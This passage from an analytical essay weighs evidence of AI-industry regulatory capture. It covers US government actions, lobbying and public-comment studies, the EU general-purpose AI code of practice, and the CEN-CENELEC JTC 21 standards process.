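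On 17 June, between the order and the framework, Trump sat beside the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind at a meeting of G7 members, partner countries and AI executives in Evian, France. That shows they had access to the president, but not what they discussed. The action against Anthropic more strongly suggests influence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon apparently prompted it by telling the government about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. If the department would not otherwise have acted, Amazon had influence in Yackee's sense. But Amazon may also have been right about the risk, and a single decision is not enough to show control.

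The absence of public records is not evidence of capture, since a government may have good reasons to hide which dangerous abilities it tests for. The restrictions have also hurt two of the leading developers, which would be surprising if those developers controlled the system. The framework also does not closely resemble the older kind of capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which other companies can download and run themselves. A developer trying to use regulation against cheaper rivals would presumably want those models covered.

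But secrecy prevents outsiders from testing any of these theories. Suppose a company persuaded officials to set the threshold for review just above the capabilities of its next model. Its competitors could notice and object if the rule were published, but because it is secret, they might never learn where the threshold was.

### Research on AI companies' influence

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). These figures measure lobbying effort, much of which may cancel out because companies want different things.

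Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews about how the industry influences policy. They spoke in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Interviewees saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence through academia in 10.

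Agenda-setting here is broader than Yackee's agenda building. It includes persuading officials that regulation would make the US lose a race with China, promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for a rule, and choosing how to measure harm. One former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they know more than the government. A company could do all of this without affecting the text of any particular proposal.

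The study is evidence of what informed people believed in early 2024, before most of the decisions described above, but it does not measure influence. The list may have prompted some answers, and the industry's account is missing. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. They worried more about industry obtaining weak rules or none than about large companies using strict rules against competitors. They also named 14 goals that regulation should serve, which illustrates how hard it would be to apply a definition of capture based on the public interest.

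News reports have similar limits as evidence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common categories were shaping public debate and evading or disputing existing laws. Their count depends on what journalists chose to cover, and they say it does not measure the extent of capture.

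In a larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI dockets. The dockets included requests for information as well as proposed rules. For comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

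Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by supplying more technical information. That seems right for comments, but it doesn't rule out capture. Citations are only one kind of evidence, and a company can describe its own systems without citing anything. If Yackee is right about private conversations, a company with access to officials may also save its best data for a meeting. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, also complicate the conclusion because they cited considerably more legal and government sources than those businesses did.

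Supplying evidence does not necessarily change a rule. *DOCKET* (2026) examined whether comments change US rules in general. It paired comments with provisions that agencies had altered or added between the proposed and final rule, and used a language model to classify 1,000 of these pairs. In 13.8% of them, the final rule adopted wording from the comment that was not in the proposal, and in another 15.8% it addressed the same concern in the agency's own words. A human check confirmed 80% of the cases of borrowed wording, which would lower the 13.8% to about 11%. Since the sample contained only provisions that had changed, the rate for all comments is probably lower.

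Yackee asked commenters whether they had also spoken to officials in private, but none of these studies included that question. AV STEP would be a good case to try it on, because it has a published proposal, a list of commenters and a clear outcome, and a researcher could still telephone the commenters.

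## The European Union's AI code of practice and technical standards

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but it leaves much of the detail on how to comply to other documents. One is a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as GPT and Gemini, which independent experts wrote in 2024 and 2025. Private standards bodies are still writing most of the technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Neither process works like US notice and comment, so Yackee's ideas need more adapting here than in the American cases.

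### Who wrote the code of practice

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, chose 13 experts to draft the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs write in the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the selection criteria included independence and an absence of financial interests.

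An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The experts then published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and invited comments on each. Surveys on the first two drew 354 and 336 responses. The final code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July.

Nearly 1,000 people attended an online plenary at the start, including academics and representatives of civil society groups and model providers (the companies that develop the models). The European Commission also invited providers to separate workshops with the chairs at each stage of drafting, because they were the code's "main addressees". Providers would have to carry out its measures, and they knew things about their own models that the chairs could not easily learn elsewhere. Yackee's explanation of why officials take lobbyists' calls fits these workshops well, although the workshops were not secret.

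### The complaint of privileged access

In April 2025 two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving technology companies too much access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of workshop invitees. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops. In the larger meetings, their representatives could submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the chairs should answer, but they could not unmute themselves or type comments.

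Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission had promised transparency about the provider workshops, but the campaigners' sources said other participants never received the minutes. If so, opponents could not respond to what the companies had told the chairs. A record of each contact, which Wagner suggested for US agencies, would have addressed this problem.

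The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had several large technology companies among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. These summaries could affect which arguments the drafters noticed, but the report gives no example of a slanted one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

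The Commission had not answered the campaigners' questions by the time they published. It had earlier given a fair reason for consulting providers separately in the workshops, but that reason does not explain why civil society had to wait until the third draft for the same opportunity.

Companies thought the process favoured their critics. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was true of the number of participants but not of time with the chairs. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that the code went beyond the AI Act. The US government also wrote to the Commission, calling the code excessively burdensome.

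### One risk through four texts

The code requires providers of the most advanced models to assess "systemic" risks, or risks of large-scale harm. Companies and civil society groups disagreed about whether the list of these risks should include large-scale illegal discrimination. The table applies Yackee's coding to this provision, with −1 again meaning less regulation.

| Text | Must providers assess large-scale discrimination? | Change from previous text |
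|---|---|---:|
| First draft, November 2024 | Yes | – |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Yes | 0 |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Only if it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | −1 |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not by name, but providers must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights | 0 |

Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional risk. They score −1, matching the third draft, which made that change. Article 19 objected that the second draft already made too many risks to fundamental rights optional, which scores +1 and does not match. Civil society groups then protested against the third draft, but the final code still named only four risks that every provider of an advanced model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks;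 and harmful manipulation.

That suggests influence, but the chairs may have had their own reasons. They could have accepted the companies' argument because it was a good reading of the law. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler model can discriminate too. The Commission was also promising to apply the Act in an "innovation-friendly" way, which may have affected the chairs whether or not Google and Microsoft wrote to them.

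The campaigners chose this example because companies had won, and they found similar changes on copyright. The third draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it. A non-profit representative told the campaigners that the industry had also pushed back against outside evaluation of models, but the final code still requires it for the most advanced models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

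The last round of changes came after the campaigners' report and had no public draft. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access during this round. The alleged contacts resemble the ex parte contacts that Yackee studied more closely than the workshops do, because other participants could not comment on a new text before it became final.

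### The code's status

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code in August 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed it, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign it.

Providers that do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code* explains. The need for signatures still gave companies a bargaining advantage that a firm facing a compulsory US rule does not have. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" if providers stayed out, so the drafters had to offer enough to get them to sign. A company could therefore win a concession by credibly threatening not to sign, without supplying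 any technical information. Meta's refusal suggests that the drafters did not concede everything it wanted.

The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers, but following the code does not create that presumption. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliamentary Research Service updates. The Commission instead pointed companies to the code.

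### Who writes the technical standards

For high-risk systems, the Commission did request standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. The Commission sends observers, who advise on the law but do not vote or write the text.

Nobody has published an official breakdown of the experts' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) made its own count, which Euronews (2025) reported in detail. Of the 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Civil society made up 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

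The European Commission (2025) answered that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200 and the campaigners were right about the 143 they identified, companies and consultancies would make up between 39% and 68% of members, depending on how many of the other 57 came from business. In a later reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Some consultants may describe themselves as independent, which could explain part of the difference between the two counts.

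The Commission also defended industry's central role. Turning broad legal requirements into specifications that companies can follow and testers can check takes detailed technical knowledge. Companies will also be the main users of the standards, so leaving them out could produce tests that nobody can perform.

The campaigners object that the standards also involve political choices. An engineer can explain how to measure whether hiring software rejects more women than men, but deciding how large a difference the law should allow takes more than engineering, and a company selling the software has an interest in where that limit is set.

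Civil society has some formal influence on these choices. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, has experts in all the working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management. It represents business, but its members may have little in common with large companies such as Microsoft. The EU helps pay for this participation, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work and the trade union confederation €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the work and a shortage of expertise in standards.

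### Limited access to drafts

CEN and CENELEC tell participants not to share working documents outside the bodies involved. Their code of conduct also restricts experts from revealing who took part in a discussion or whom they represented. A researcher trying to repeat Yackee's telephone survey would have trouble even finding the participants.

The public gets one chance to comment on a draft standard, during a stage called the public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people and organisations in a member country can respond even if they do not belong to their national standards body. The enquiry is the closest equivalent to notice and comment. But experts have already done much of the drafting by then, and reading the draft may cost money. The German standards body, DIN (2026), offered copies of one AI draft from €149.80 while the enquiry was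 open.

Corporate Europe Observatory raised its concerns about the standards with the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and ensure that minutes and working documents became public. In 2024 the EU's highest court had found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission replied that this public interest applies only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's official record. It argued that releasing earlier documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covered minutes and lists of participants.

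Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision is evidence that the Commission checks the standards, but outsiders still cannot see who asked for what during drafting.

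### Delay

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, limited resources, new legal requirements and the need for agreement within a large and varied committee.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC told the committee to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. It could also favour large companies, which can more easily pay someone to work on standards full time.

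The EU then postponed the rules themselves, citing the missing standards as one reason. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Companies that wanted more time benefited, as they might from agenda blocking, but there is no evidence that anyone slowed the committee on purpose. The delay also did not satisfy everyone who thinks the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

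By October 2026 one standard, EN 18286, had legal effect. It covers the quality management systems that companies use to oversee their AI products. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development.

### What capture would mean here

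Yackee's definition of capture is hard to apply to JTC 21, which is not an agency and includes company experts by design. Even if companies had most of the seats, that would show that they had access to the drafting, not that they controlled a public body.

Her test makes more sense for the Commission, which decides whether a standard gets legal effect. If it routinely approved whatever industry experts sent, despite objections from consumer groups and member states, that would be evidence of control. But the Commission has already rejected one option that would have saved some companies work. Before CEN and CENELEC finished EN 18286, it considered whether companies could meet the Act's quality management requirement by using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which some already followed. It decided they could not, because that standard's concept of risk differed from the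 Act's.

The Commission can reject a standard that does not meet the legal requirements, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of one that does. Industry experts could therefore have considerable influence over the details without controlling the Commission. To measure that influence, a researcher would need the successive drafts and a record of what each expert requested, which CEN and CENELEC do not publish.
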